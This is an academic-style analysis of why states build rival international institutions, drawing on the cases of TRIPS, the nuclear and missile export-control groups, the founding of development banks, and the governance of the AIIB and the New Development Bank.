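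They reason that a small, committed group can agree on more demanding rules. Suppose five states want treaties of strength 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and every decision needs unanimous consent. If all five write the treaty together, the least willing state can veto anything much stronger than it likes. If the two most willing states write it alone, they can settle somewhere between 8 and 10. The third state must then accept that treaty or stay outside, and if it joins, it can't weaken the rules without the founders' consent. By admitting states one at a time, starting with the most willing, the founders may end up with a large membership and a stronger treaty than all five would have written together.

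Some evidence suggests that adding members makes an institution shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Trade between members beyond what these factors predict can then be attributed to the institution. This effect was largest when the institutions had the fewest members, and it shrank as others joined until it was no longer statistically significant. The result fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, although the early members may simply have been countries with more trade to gain.

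The prospect of later admission gives an outsider a reason to wait. In 1960 Britain helped found the European Free Trade Association as a rival to the European Economic Community, but it applied to join the Community only a year later. France vetoed that application and a second one, and Britain was not admitted until 1973. It belonged to the Association in the meantime, but this evidently did not make up for being outside the larger market.

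### How the rich countries moved patents into the trade talks

The history of patent rules shows Gruber's mechanism affecting many states. In the late 1970s American companies complained that developing countries gave their inventions too little protection. They first tried to strengthen the Paris Convention, the main treaty on patents, through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Developing countries wanted to revise the treaty to lower the minimum standards for themselves. Because each country had one vote, neither side could get its way.

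By the early 1980s the companies had persuaded the US government and other rich countries to look elsewhere. In September 1986 governments opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks under the GATT and put intellectual property on the agenda. Their declaration promised that this would not prejudice work under way in WIPO and other bodies. Developing countries expected to confine the subject to counterfeit goods, but the United States used the talks, together with threats of trade sanctions, to broaden it. The GATT secretariat produced a draft that governments had to accept or reject as a whole, and the final text was almost identical.

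The rich countries insisted on a single package, so a developing country that refused the rules on patents would also lose the promised access to North American and European markets, including an end to quotas on textiles. The package contained a new legal version of the GATT, and the United States and others announced that they would withdraw from the original. A developing country could have stayed in the old GATT, but its most important customers would have left. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries accepted the change of venue because they were so concerned about being excluded from the new trade system.

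The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) of 1994. It sets minimum standards for every WTO member, and members can enforce it through the WTO's dispute procedure. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, describes the domestic changes it required as profound and costly. Every government consented, but Richard Steinberg argues in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) that consensus in the GATT and the WTO can hide considerable pressure. When powerful states use leverage from outside the negotiations, everyone may agree to a lopsided bargain that leaves some of them worse off. Whether developing countries lost from the Uruguay Round as a whole is less clear, because it also ended the textile quotas.

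Developing countries continued to dispute TRIPS after accepting it. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* traces how they and their allies took their objections to bodies concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates suited them better. They questioned the TRIPS rules there and developed new ones. Some of this work affected the WTO, whose members declared in 2001 that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. WIPO also regained some of its influence. It helped countries carry out TRIPS, and when the trade talks stalled it again became the main place to negotiate new intellectual property treaties. In 2024 its members adopted a treaty that developing countries had sought for years, which requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources they have used.

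Scholars who expect dissatisfied states to contest institutions can fairly cite these moves, as well as the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety of 2000. Developing countries led the negotiations for that protocol to keep more control over genetically modified organisms than the WTO seemed to allow. But almost all of these states stayed in the WTO while they did this, and they mostly used bodies that already existed. Jupille and his co-authors would expect this of members with too little say, who try other existing institutions before creating new ones.

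China is a stronger example of an outsider seeking entry. It applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 and didn't organise a rival trade system during the fifteen years it waited before joining the WTO in December 2001. To join, it accepted harsher terms than those for existing members, including a twelve-year procedure that let other countries restrict surges of Chinese goods.

### India and the nuclear suppliers

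In the patent dispute, developing countries could join if they accepted the terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, is a better test of exclusion. Supplier states created the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and in 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries, such as India, that did not put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection.

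This harmed India's power programme. India built reactors of its own design, bought what it could from Russia, and by the mid-2000s was running some of its plants well below capacity because it was short of uranium. It complained for decades that the rules were discriminatory, but it did not found a competing group. Nearly every country with the technology was already a member of the existing group.

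India then sought an exemption. Under an agreement with the United States, it separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors and brought its export controls into line with the group's. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its ban. India has since bought uranium from several members, so it has much of what membership would bring, but no vote on the rules. It applied for membership in May 2016. The group decides by consensus, and China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was still not a member in 2025.

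Between June 2016 and January 2018, India's persistence won it membership in the other three main export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials.

### China and the missile exporters

One of those groups, the Missile Technology Control Regime, has kept China out. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members restrict exports according to a common list and admit new members by consensus.

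China promised in the early 1990s to follow the group's guidelines, partly to get American sanctions lifted. In 2002 it published export rules and a control list much like the group's own, and in 2004 it applied to join. The United States and others were not satisfied that Chinese firms had stopped selling missile technology, and China was still outside in 2025. (Each country now has a say over the other's application. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and can block India there, while India can block China in the missile group.)

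China did not found a rival group of missile exporters. But in 2021, seventeen years after the failed application, it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that criticised export restrictions on developing countries and asked for a wider discussion of them, which is a mild form of regime shifting.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence than the Indian one because China lost little by being excluded. It can build its own missiles, and membership would not have entitled it to anyone else's technology, so it lost mainly some standing and a voice in the rules. It therefore had little reason to build a rival institution in response.

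Even so, both cases are a problem for one of the propositions that Morse and Keohane suggest testing, which is that contested multilateralism is more common where an institution can change its rules only by unanimity. Both export-control groups work by consensus, and each kept out a very large state for years, but neither state founded a competitor in response.

### Counting the rivals that nobody founded

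Almost all of Morse and Keohane's cases involve a challenge, so they can't show how often exclusion leads to a rival institution. Suppose there were 200 instances in which an institution barred a state that wanted to join, that 8 of them led to a rival, and that 2 more rivals had other causes. Someone who studied only the 10 rivals would find exclusion behind 80 per cent of them and might conclude that it is a powerful cause. Yet only 4 per cent of the exclusions produced a rival, and this is the figure that matters to a government deciding whether to keep another state out.

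Nobody seems to have a good count of the 200. The count should exclude non-members that don't want to join. Formal applications are easier to count, but they leave out governments that didn't apply because they expected a refusal. The count should also record what excluded states got instead. Incumbents may have given some of them concessions to keep them from founding a rival, in which case the lack of a rival would support the first view as much as this one. India's 2008 exemption does not seem to be an example. India had not threatened to found a competing group, and the United States promoted the exemption because it wanted India as a partner.

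The Indian and Chinese cases can't supply the missing rate either, because they include only cases where no rival was founded. They show that a large, capable state can remain excluded for a long time without founding one. Space policy offers an example of an excluded state building an alternative. China never became a partner in the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has largely barred NASA from working with it. China built its own station, and in 2021 it and Russia invited other countries to join them in building a research base on the Moon. But the Chinese government had approved its space station programme in 1992, so China might have done much the same even if the Americans had let it in.

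### What the view predicts for a closed club

On this view, if a group of powerful states formed a closed club, dissatisfied states would respond in different ways. Those that could join but disliked the terms would mostly accept them once the club was running, provided that staying out left them noticeably worse off. Members with too little say would stay and take their complaints to other existing bodies. States that the club refused to admit would apply anyway, adopt some of its rules to look suitable, and seek exemptions or private deals with individual members. A few might found a rival, but only after all other options had failed for years.

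The prediction about barred states is the least secure of these. It rests mainly on the cost of founding a rival institution and on a handful of cases. Gruber's argument does not support it, and the sequence of options was worked out for states that have an institution to use. The prediction is also weaker where members give no sign of ever letting the barred state in, because India and China could both hope for admission or at least partial access.

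The evidence against the view would be strongest if a barred state founded a well-funded rival soon after its exclusion, without first seeking admission or an exemption, and especially if other outsiders joined that rival and then turned down membership in the club. A declaration or a founding ceremony would not be enough, since these require little commitment. The absence of a rival would do little to confirm the view unless exclusion was clearly denying the state something it wanted.

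## The view that rising powers build their own institutions in any case

On the third view, a state whose wealth and power are growing will want international institutions that it leads, and might found them, whatever the existing ones offer it. Its diplomats' complaints about membership rules or voting shares may be sincere, but resolving them would not remove that wish. Similarly, China might have built its own space station even if the United States had let it join the International Space Station.

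### What an incumbent cannot offer

The BRICS are a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and South Africa joined soon afterwards. In *The BRICS*, Stuenkel (2016) argues strongly that the group's new banks are a way to gain the privileges of leadership and slowly make the United States less central to international institutions. He thinks this is a better way to understand the banks than asking, as commentators often do, whether they show that the group accepts or rejects Western rules.

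A state that leads an institution has a large say in where it is based, who runs it, what it works on first and which governments it invites. A state that founds a new institution can claim these privileges immediately. The leader of an existing institution can offer a challenger more votes, but it can't offer leadership without giving up its own.

An acceptable reform may therefore not exist. In the earlier bargaining example, the challenger settled because partial reform was worth 5 to it and a rival institution only 4. Suppose that running its own institution also gives it standing and independence worth another 4, which makes the rival worth 8. The defender gets 5 if a rival appears, so it will accept only reforms that leave it with more than 5. If the most generous of these is worth 7 to the challenger, no bargain is possible, even though nobody has misjudged anything and no veto player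 has interfered.

The bargaining model also treats reform and a rival institution as alternatives, but in practice the challenger can accept the reform, keep its seat and build the rival a few years later, because dual membership is common. A promise not to build a rival would be hard to enforce against a state that expects to be much stronger in ten years, so the defender has less reason to make concessions.

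Other scholars stress different rewards. Yang (2016), in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and Status-Seeking*, argues that China created the bank to raise its international status. Lai-Ha Chan interprets it as soft balancing, or opposing a stronger state by economic and diplomatic means instead of military ones. In Chan's account, China's money and huge domestic market drew Asian states other than Japan away from the United States. A government with that aim would gain little from a larger vote in a bank that the Americans still led.

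Status is a less clear case. Yang uses social identity theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people compare their own group with others. Scholars who apply it to states usually expect a state to seek acceptance from the leading group if that group seems open to newcomers, and otherwise to compete or find another way to distinguish itself. So a generous welcome might well satisfy a state that wants status, but not one that wants to weaken the leader.

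Some survey evidence suggests that more votes would not satisfy rising powers. In *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen (2020) asked political and societal elites in six countries about eight international institutions. They found no evidence that elites' views of how much say their country had in an institution affected how legitimate they considered it. The best predictor of perceived legitimacy was whether elites thought the institution was well governed. This only partly supports the third view. It suggests that votes are the wrong thing to offer, but some other reform might still work. A government can also found a rival to an institution that its elites consider legitimate.

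### Ikenberry and Lim on China's choices

*China's emerging institutional statecraft* (Ikenberry and Lim, 2017) sets out five ways a rising state can deal with existing institutions.

| Option | What the state does | What China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo stakeholder | Joins and accepts the rules | The ordinary benefits of cooperation, such as trade under WTO rules |
| Authority-seeking stakeholder | Joins and presses for more votes or posts | More control over decisions, as in its push for votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
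| Institutional obstruction | Joins and hinders rules it dislikes | Protection from those rules, as in the Security Council |
| External innovation | Founds a new institution | Business for its firms, influence, and a chance to promote other rules |
| Opposition | Stays out or ignores the rules | Freedom of action, as in the South China Sea |

China accepts that a principle exists under which other states have a responsibility to protect people from atrocities when their own government fails to, but it has worked quietly in the Security Council to limit the principle's definition and use.

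Ikenberry and Lim's list resembles the sequence that Jupille, Mattli and Snidal proposed, in which governments create an institution only after easier options have failed. But in Ikenberry and Lim's account, a state can combine the options. China can ask for more votes in one institution, obstruct another and found a third in the same year. On this view, a new institution does not prove that an attempt at reform failed.

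Ikenberry and Lim also separate three things that people call "the existing order": the privileges of American leadership, liberal rules on matters such as trade and human rights, and the older principle of state sovereignty. China would like to reduce American privileges, supports some liberal rules and resists others, and defends sovereignty. A bank under Chinese leadership could therefore compete with the United States for influence while copying most of the World Bank's rules.

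Some of China's gains from founding a bank are commercial. New projects abroad give work to Chinese construction firms that have too little at home. The projects may also earn China a better return on its foreign reserves than American government bonds do. Working with experienced lenders reduces the risk of bad loans like those China made when lending alone.

The gains in influence are less direct. If borrowers can borrow elsewhere, China can press for more authority in the World Bank by threatening to work through other lenders. In smaller countries, firms that depend on trade with China have a reason to urge their governments to stay on good terms with it. Ikenberry and Lim are more doubtful that China could use a new bank to spread very different rules, because it would need other members' consent and bond investors' confidence.

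Ikenberry and Lim call the motives for China's bank "likely over-determined", meaning that more than one of them may have been enough to produce it. If so, giving China more votes in the existing banks would have removed one motive and left others. This is the best argument for the view that rising powers build their own institutions in any case. However, Ikenberry and Lim mostly infer the motives from what China stood to gain, and a state may benefit from an institution that it would not have founded if it had got its way elsewhere. One of the gains they list, leverage to obtain more votes in the old institutions, would matter much less to a state that already had those votes.

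### Zürn on entrenched inequality

The German political scientist Michael Zürn starts from the institutions instead of from the rising state. Zürn (2018), in *Contested Global Governance*, argues that the system of global governance has itself produced the challenges to it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. International institutions gained a great deal of authority in the 1990s. Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority, and legitimation*, points to their enforcement of peace, their protection of human rights and their pressure on governments to open their economies.
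2. Nothing like a domestic separation of powers restrains this authority, so the most powerful states can keep a privileged role and apply the rules selectively.
3. Other states see the inequality as illegitimate, and it matters more to them as the institutions become more intrusive.
4. They contest the institutions, partly by using or founding others.

Zürn calls this last step counter-institutionalization. His book *A Theory of Global Governance*, as quoted in Pegram's (2019) review, defines it as practices that use some international institutions to weaken or challenge others. This is close to contested multilateralism, but Zürn also explains why it happens.

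The explanation applies to established powers too. According to the book chapter *Counter-Institutionalization in the Global Governance System*, Western states build and use parallel bodies especially when the main institution gives every state one vote, because they want a system that preserves their privileges. Their transfer of patent rules from WIPO to the trade talks fits this explanation well. Rising powers use the same strategy against institutions with a Western bias. They want to change those institutions (Hirschman's "voice") more than to leave them ("exit").

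Zürn is concerned with a broader inequality than under-representation. The World Bank's president, for example, has always been an American, by an informal understanding. A country could have votes in proportion to its economy and still have no real chance of choosing the president.

Zürn therefore disagrees with Ikenberry and Lim about what reform would achieve. His theory implies that if the members of a powerful institution removed its main inequalities, rising powers would have less reason to build rivals. Pegram reports the book's finding that global governance tends to deepen when those in authority respond with substantial reform and to decline when they respond with symbolic gestures. Ikenberry and Lim give reasons to expect the building of rivals to continue after such reform, since Chinese firms would still want contracts and the Chinese government would still want influence over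 its neighbours.

They would also look for rivals in different places. Zürn's argument points to institutions that have a lot of authority and distribute it unequally, whoever the dissatisfied states are. Ikenberry and Lim's points to whatever fields offer a rising state the largest gains at a price it can afford. On balance, Zürn gives the third view less support than one might expect. His account explains why a few extra votes might not be enough, but it leaves open the possibility that a deeper reform would be. (He does note that rising powers suspect stronger institutions of prolonging Western dominance, so they might distrust even a generous offer.)

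### A new development bank every three years

The history of multilateral development banks seems to give the third view some statistical support. These banks pool capital from several governments and lend for projects such as roads and power stations. The political scientist Miles Kellerman found that their number has grown steadily since 1945, by about one every three years. Many of them overlap, which would be odd if governments created new banks only to do what no existing bank does.

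Kellerman explains the pattern with a two-step model. First, a coalition that dislikes an existing bank's lending and procedures founds a new one. If the coalition is short of capital, it has to accept money from rich outsiders, who want votes and senior posts in return. The outsiders gradually use these to make the new bank resemble the old one, a change Kellerman calls reversion. Second, reversion makes some of the founders dissatisfied again, and they create another bank.

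The founders of the Asian Development Bank wanted an Asian institution with one vote for each country, but they could not pay for it. When the bank was founded in 1966, votes depended on capital, states from outside the region had about 48 per cent of the votes, and the United States and Japan were joint largest shareholders. Agriculture and industry, which the founders had wanted to favour, fell from about 36 per cent of lending in 1968–70 to 10 per cent in 2014–16. The bank also suspended loans to China after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, although China objected that this broke the bank's charter. Kellerman gives a similar account of the Inter-American Development Bank, whose members include the founders of the proposed Bank of the South.

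By contrast, oil-exporting states had enough money to found the Islamic Development Bank by themselves in the 1970s, and they excluded outsiders. The bank did not undergo reversion, and Kellerman found no later bank that its founders created to replace it.

If exclusion means being barred from membership, it evidently matters little in this count, because the founders of these regional banks generally belonged to the World Bank already. But Kellerman does not suggest that they would have built new banks regardless. In his cases they had specific complaints and little power to obtain changes. Arab oil exporters even offered the World Bank more money in return for reforms, but the Bank refused. The two-step model is largely the blocked-reform view applied repeatedly.

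Most of these founders were also not rising powers in the usual sense. Nepal and Ceylon took part in the talks on the Asian bank, and neither was in a position to challenge the United States for leadership. If poor states also set up development banks, a new one is weak evidence of great-power ambition.

A simpler explanation for the steady rate could be that development banks are fairly easy to found. A bank borrows much of what it lends from private investors, against capital its members have promised, so the founders don't have to provide all the money in cash. A country can also borrow from several banks at once. Kellerman's cases suggest that keeping control of a bank is harder than founding one.

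The straight line is also weak evidence. One bank every three years comes to about two dozen over seventy years, and a graph of the running total would probably look fairly straight even if governments had founded that many at random moments. The total also includes banks that challenged nobody, such as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which donor countries set up in 1991 to help formerly communist economies.

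### Why in some fields and not in others

The main weakness of the third view is that a wish for autonomy that is fairly constant across fields can't by itself explain why rival institutions appear in only some of them. China presumably wants independence in trade and nuclear exports as much as in development finance. Yet it waited fifteen years to enter the world trade system, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group instead of organising a competitor.

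Part of the answer may be that a state already has the privileges it wants in some institutions. China has a permanent seat and a veto in the UN Security Council, and Ikenberry and Lim note that it has opposed calls to reform the Council. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues more generally that veto rights have helped keep dissatisfied states inside international organisations. This fits Stuenkel's emphasis on privileges quite well, but it weakens the claim that rising powers build their own institutions in any case. If a veto can keep a state content with one institution, influence inside an institution affects what the state builds outside it.

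Timing raises the same problem. According to Kellerman, some Asian governments were discussing an alternative to the Asian Development Bank as early as 1991, more than twenty years before China proposed one. A supporter of the third view can reply that China was too poor in 1991 and acted once it had the money. That is plausible, and it gives a more precise version of the view, in which ambition leads to a rival institution when a state can afford one and others will join. But cost and the willingness of others to join are also central to the other two views, so the wish for autonomy no longer explains much.

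### The counterfactual

The blocked-reform view implies that a timely, adequate offer of influence would usually have prevented the rival institution. The third view differs in implying that it would not have, whether the state was barred from the incumbent, had too little say in it or had declined its terms. The appropriate offer would be admission for an excluded state, more power for an under-represented one, and easier terms for one that had declined to join.

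An offer is timely if it comes before the challenger has committed so much money and prestige that stopping would be embarrassing. "Adequate" is harder to define. To avoid circular reasoning, analysts need to set a standard beforehand, such as votes in line with a country's share of the world economy and a fair chance at the top post. The third view predicts that the state will build the rival even after a timely offer that meets this standard.

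The order of events doesn't show whether rising powers would have built their own institutions anyway. E-International Relations' *Contested Multilateralism as Credible Signalling* describes them as seeking change in institutions such as the World Bank and the IMF, meeting fairly successful resistance, and then founding new ones. That sequence is consistent with blocked reform causing the new institutions. But a state that had always meant to build its own would probably ask for reform first too, because it loses little by asking and a refusal gives it a good public justification.

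Cases where reform succeeded would be more informative. If a state obtained most of what it asked for and then dropped its plans, that would support the blocked-reform view, particularly if the plans were serious. If it accepted the reform and kept building at the same pace, the third view would look much stronger. An offer might also lead a state to build a smaller rival, or one that works more closely with the incumbent. Records of what officials said before they received an offer would also help, because afterwards they have good reason to present their choice as unavoidable.

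China already belonged to the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank when it proposed its own bank in 2013. Its decision can therefore help show whether more influence in those banks would have kept it from creating a new one, but not whether admission would satisfy a state that an institution had excluded.

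## Why the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank were founded, and who joined

Commentators usually present the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the New Development Bank as rivals to the World Bank, the IMF and the Asian Development Bank. China already belonged to all three older institutions when it helped to found the new ones. Beijing took over China's seat at the World Bank from Taipei in 1980 and joined the Asian Development Bank in 1986. Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, which founded the New Development Bank with China, were also World Bank members. As members, the five countries complained that they had too little say in these institutions, and they disliked some of the ways the existing banks lent.

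Under the AIIB's charter, only members of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank may join, so a state barred from both can't turn to the AIIB as a substitute.

### China's votes and China's complaints

In 2013, when it proposed the AIIB, China produced about 12 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. Its share of votes was well below that.

| Institution | China's votes | Largest shareholders' votes |
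|---|---|---|
| World Bank, as agreed in 2010 | about 4.4% | United States, about 16% |
| IMF, before its 2010 reform took effect | 3.8% | United States, about 17% |
| Asian Development Bank, 2015 | 5.5% | Japan, 12.8%; United States, 12.7% |

These figures should be read with care, because the United States also had a smaller share of the votes in all three institutions than its share of world output, which was about 22 per cent. But the United States could block changes to the charters of the World Bank and the IMF by itself, since these changes require 85 per cent of the votes and it held more than 15 per cent. By custom, an American ran the World Bank, a European ran the IMF and a Japanese national ran the Asian Development Bank. China had no veto and no claim to any of the top posts.

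China did have some influence at the World Bank. Ray (2020), in *Who Controls Multilateral Development Finance*, calculated that 13 of the 189 members of the bank's main lending arm could together command a simple majority on its board, and China is one of the 13.

Wang and Sampson (2022), in *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, studied Chinese representatives' speeches at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank from the 1990s to 2021, and interviewed current and former staff. They identify four persistent complaints. Two concern policy, namely that the banks attached intrusive conditions and safeguards (rules that protect the environment and local people from a project's effects) to their loans, and that they were moving money away from infrastructure. The other two concern structure, namely that China had too few votes and that donor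 countries dominated the banks.

China objected to the World Bank's policies before it sought more voting power there. In 1997 its finance minister asked the Bank to keep financing infrastructure directly. In 1999 campaigners for Tibet, with support in the US Congress, attacked a Bank project that would have resettled farmers in Qinghai province. The Bank halted the project, and China withdrew it in 2000, angry at what it saw as interference in its domestic politics. Chinese representatives began pressing for more voting power only in the mid-2000s. At about the same time, China and other borrowers threatened to stop borrowing from the Bank because of its anti-corruption investigations.

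### The reform that Congress held up

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that would raise China's share of the votes to about 6.1 per cent, the third largest. They meant it to take effect by the autumn of 2012. To take effect, it needed the support of members with 85 per cent of the votes, which gave the United States a veto, and the US government couldn't consent without Congress's approval.

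According to *Explaining Foreign Support for China's Global Economic Leadership* (Broz, Zhang and Wang 2020), President Obama and the Treasury supported the IMF reform, but Republicans in the House of Representatives refused to take up the legislation. Many had long opposed the IMF, and they were unwilling to accept any loss of American influence in it. Congress finally approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect in late January 2016, less than two weeks after the AIIB opened.

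This closely matches the veto path in Morse and Keohane's decision tree, because the American executive was willing to make a concession but a domestic veto player stopped it. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, likewise said in June 2015 that American legislators had pushed China into launching the AIIB.

His explanation is incomplete, though, because more votes at the IMF would not have given China more say over development lending, especially at the Asian Development Bank, the AIIB's nearest counterpart. The IMF lends to governments that are short of foreign currency and doesn't finance roads or power stations.

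Reform was also slow at the World Bank. In 2010 its members agreed to raise the voting share of developing and formerly communist countries from 42.6 to 47.19 per cent. China gained the most, 1.64 percentage points. According to Wang and Sampson, the Bank did not carry out this reform until 2016, partly for administrative reasons but mainly because rich members were reluctant to give up power. Vestergaard and Wade note that any such reform is difficult because the Bank's rules let each shareholder veto the dilution of its own share when the Bank raises capital. So even if Congress had acted promptly on the IMF, China would still have faced resistance in the development banks.

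### The founding of the AIIB

Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in Jakarta in October 2013. On 24 October 2014 China and twenty other Asian governments signed a memorandum in Beijing. The signatories included India, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam, but not Japan, South Korea, Australia or any European government. Negotiators then wrote a charter, which fifty governments signed on 29 June 2015. It came into force that December, and the bank opened in Beijing on 16 January 2016.

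Many of the people who set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank had worked at the older development banks. Jin Liqun, its first president, had been a vice-president of the Asian Development Bank. Natalie Lichtenstein, an American who had spent most of her career as a lawyer at the World Bank, led the legal work on the charter.

The founders set the AIIB's capital at $100 billion. Members pay in a fifth of their subscriptions and promise to pay the rest if the bank needs it. The bank allocates shares largely according to the size of members' economies, and Asian and other regional members must normally hold at least 75 per cent of the capital.

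Each member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gets one vote per $100,000 share, plus an equal portion of the 12 per cent of all votes that the bank divides among members. Founding members get another 600 votes each. Under the founders' original subscriptions, China had 297,804 votes for its shares, 600 as a founding member and about 2,430 from the equal portion, for a total of roughly 300,800 out of 1.15 million, or 26.1 per cent.

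China's exact share of the votes matters because the biggest decisions require three-quarters of the votes as well as two-thirds of the members. China can therefore block a capital increase, a change in the structure of the board or the choice of a president, but it can't approve a loan by itself. In 2015 Chinese officials said new members would gradually dilute this share, but that hasn't happened so far. Wang and Sampson put it at 26.59 per cent in 2022, after dozens more countries had joined, most with very small stakes.

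The AIIB's lending rules address some of China's old complaints. Wang and Sampson report that the bank does not require borrowers to make market reforms or improve their governance, and lets them use their own environmental and social safeguards where these are good enough. Its policy also forbids staff to interfere in members' political affairs and requires them to consider only economic matters. The World Bank's charter has contained almost the same words since 1944, so China evidently objected to how the World Bank had come to interpret them.

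The AIIB's directors don't live in Beijing, where the bank is based, whereas the World Bank's directors have offices at its headquarters. This saves money and time but leaves more decisions to the AIIB's managers. Huikuri and Shim (2026), in *Not Two Worlds*, found that the board had approved every loan proposal unanimously. Staff drop doubtful projects before the board votes. Informal influence over the staff's choices may therefore matter more than votes on the board.

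Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the AIIB's communications, resigned in June 2023 and alleged that Communist Party members operated as a hidden government inside the bank. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank. The bank's internal review found no evidence of improper influence, but the review was not independent.

### The founding of the New Development Bank

India proposed a joint development bank at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in March 2012, and the leaders agreed on the idea in Durban a year later. They announced the New Development Bank at their summit in Fortaleza, Brazil, on 15 July 2014 (Kellerman, *The proliferation of multilateral development banks*, 2018). It opened in Shanghai in July 2015.

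Each of the New Development Bank's five founders subscribed $10 billion, including $2 billion to be paid in cash, and received 20 per cent of the votes. The bank takes most decisions by simple majority. The most important ones require two-thirds of the votes, including those of four founders, so any two founders can block them together but none has a veto alone.

The New Development Bank's five founders divided the other privileges with similar care. China got the headquarters, India the first president and South Africa the first regional office. Brazil chose the first head of the board of directors, and Russia chose the first head of the board of governors. The presidency rotates among the five countries.

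Any member of the United Nations can apply to join the New Development Bank, but the founders must together keep at least 55 per cent of the votes. No other country can have more than 7 per cent, and members that don't borrow, in practice rich countries, can't have more than 20 per cent between them.

These limits let the founders admit rich outsiders without losing control to them, which guards against the reversion Kellerman found in older development banks. The limits also give rich countries very little reason to join.

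### What the two designs suggest

The New Development Bank gave China about as few votes relative to its economic weight as the World Bank did, which suggests that this mismatch was not China's main complaint. In 2014 China produced about 60 per cent of the five founders' combined output but accepted 20 per cent of the votes, about a third of what a proportional system would have given it. At the World Bank it also had about a third of its proportional share, with 4.4 per cent of the votes and 12 per cent of world output.

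No country ranks above China in the New Development Bank. China may have valued equality with its partners more than influence proportional to its economy, or it may have accepted equality simply to reach an agreement, since India and Brazil reportedly insisted on it.

The smaller founders gained much more. South Africa had about 2 per cent of the group's output but received as many votes as China. Boston University's *Who Controls Multilateral Development Finance?*, a summary of Ray's research, reports that the two new banks did little to change the overall distribution of power in development lending but greatly increased the amount of finance controlled by the smaller BRICS countries, particularly South Africa. Under-representation explains South Africa's participation quite well.

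In the AIIB, by contrast, China holds a position much like that of the United States in the World Bank. It is the largest shareholder, can block major changes and hosts the headquarters in Beijing. Both of the bank's presidents have been former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. Xi proposed the AIIB seven months after the BRICS leaders agreed to create a bank of their own, while they were still bargaining over shares. China could have put all its money into the BRICS bank if it had only wanted to escape American dominance, so the fact that it founded a second bank suggests that it also wanted to lead.

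| | AIIB | New Development Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2016, Beijing | July 2015, Shanghai |
| Authorised capital | $100 billion | $100 billion, half of it subscribed at first |
| Founding members | 57 | 5 |
| China's votes at the start | 26.1% | 20% |
| Can China block major decisions alone? | Yes | No |

Both banks broadly follow the design of the older ones, combining shareholding governments, a professional staff and money borrowed on bond markets. Heldt and Schmidtke find that the main governance features that delegates designed at Bretton Woods in 1944 still shape the whole field, including the new banks. The AIIB in particular mainly changes who holds the votes, so it is a borderline case of contested multilateralism.

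### Votes, loan conditions and ambition

The most systematic evidence for the blocked-reform view comes from the political scientist Tyler Pratt, in *Angling for Influence* (2021). Pratt argues that states expect their influence in an institution to keep up with their power. When it doesn't, they demand more, and the bargaining often fails because neither side can be sure of the other's intentions or trust its promises. Under-represented states then build institutions they can control. Pratt tests this on the development banks governments have created since 1944 and finds that new banks are more likely when the distribution of votes in existing banks doesn't match the distribution of power.

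This correlation is hard to interpret because votes change slowly, so nearly every rising power is under-represented for a time. Even if rising powers founded banks only because they were ambitious and newly rich, under-representation would still predict new banks. Pratt tries to avoid this problem by using the votes that governments allocated at Bretton Woods, which still affect voting shares but can't result from later ambitions. This makes the finding much more convincing as a general tendency, but it doesn't show how much under-representation mattered to China in 2013, when the country had several reasons to found a bank.

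Jiajun Xu, who studies China's role in development finance, gives a historical account that supports Pratt. According to Xu, China first donated to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, hoping to gain influence from inside. It turned to the new banks when it found the American position too entrenched.

The founders' words also support this explanation for the New Development Bank. In the Fortaleza declaration, the BRICS leaders said they were disappointed and seriously concerned that the IMF reform had not taken effect. On the same day, they agreed to create a $100 billion currency reserve, which is closer to what the IMF provides than a development bank is.

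In the AIIB's charter, its founders wrote about Asia's need for infrastructure and about working with the existing banks. They did not mention dissatisfaction with existing institutions. They would probably have written the same thing whatever their motives, since they wanted European members and a good credit rating. The need they cited was at least real, since the Asian Development Bank had estimated in 2009 that Asia would need about $8 trillion of infrastructure investment by 2020.

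Disputes over loan conditions and infrastructure explain some of the AIIB's features, especially its narrow purpose and lighter demands on borrowers, but not why China needed a multilateral bank. Two large state lenders, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, were already financing infrastructure abroad on terms that Beijing set. If China had only wanted to build more railways with fewer conditions, it could have given these lenders more money.

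China's domestic and strategic aims, several of which Ikenberry and Lim list, fill part of this gap. A bank with many members also makes Chinese lending more respectable than the country's state lenders could. In April 2009, a senior figure at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Chinese government think tank, suggested an Asian infrastructure bank as a better use for China's reserves. This was before the IMF's governors approved the reform that the US Congress later delayed.

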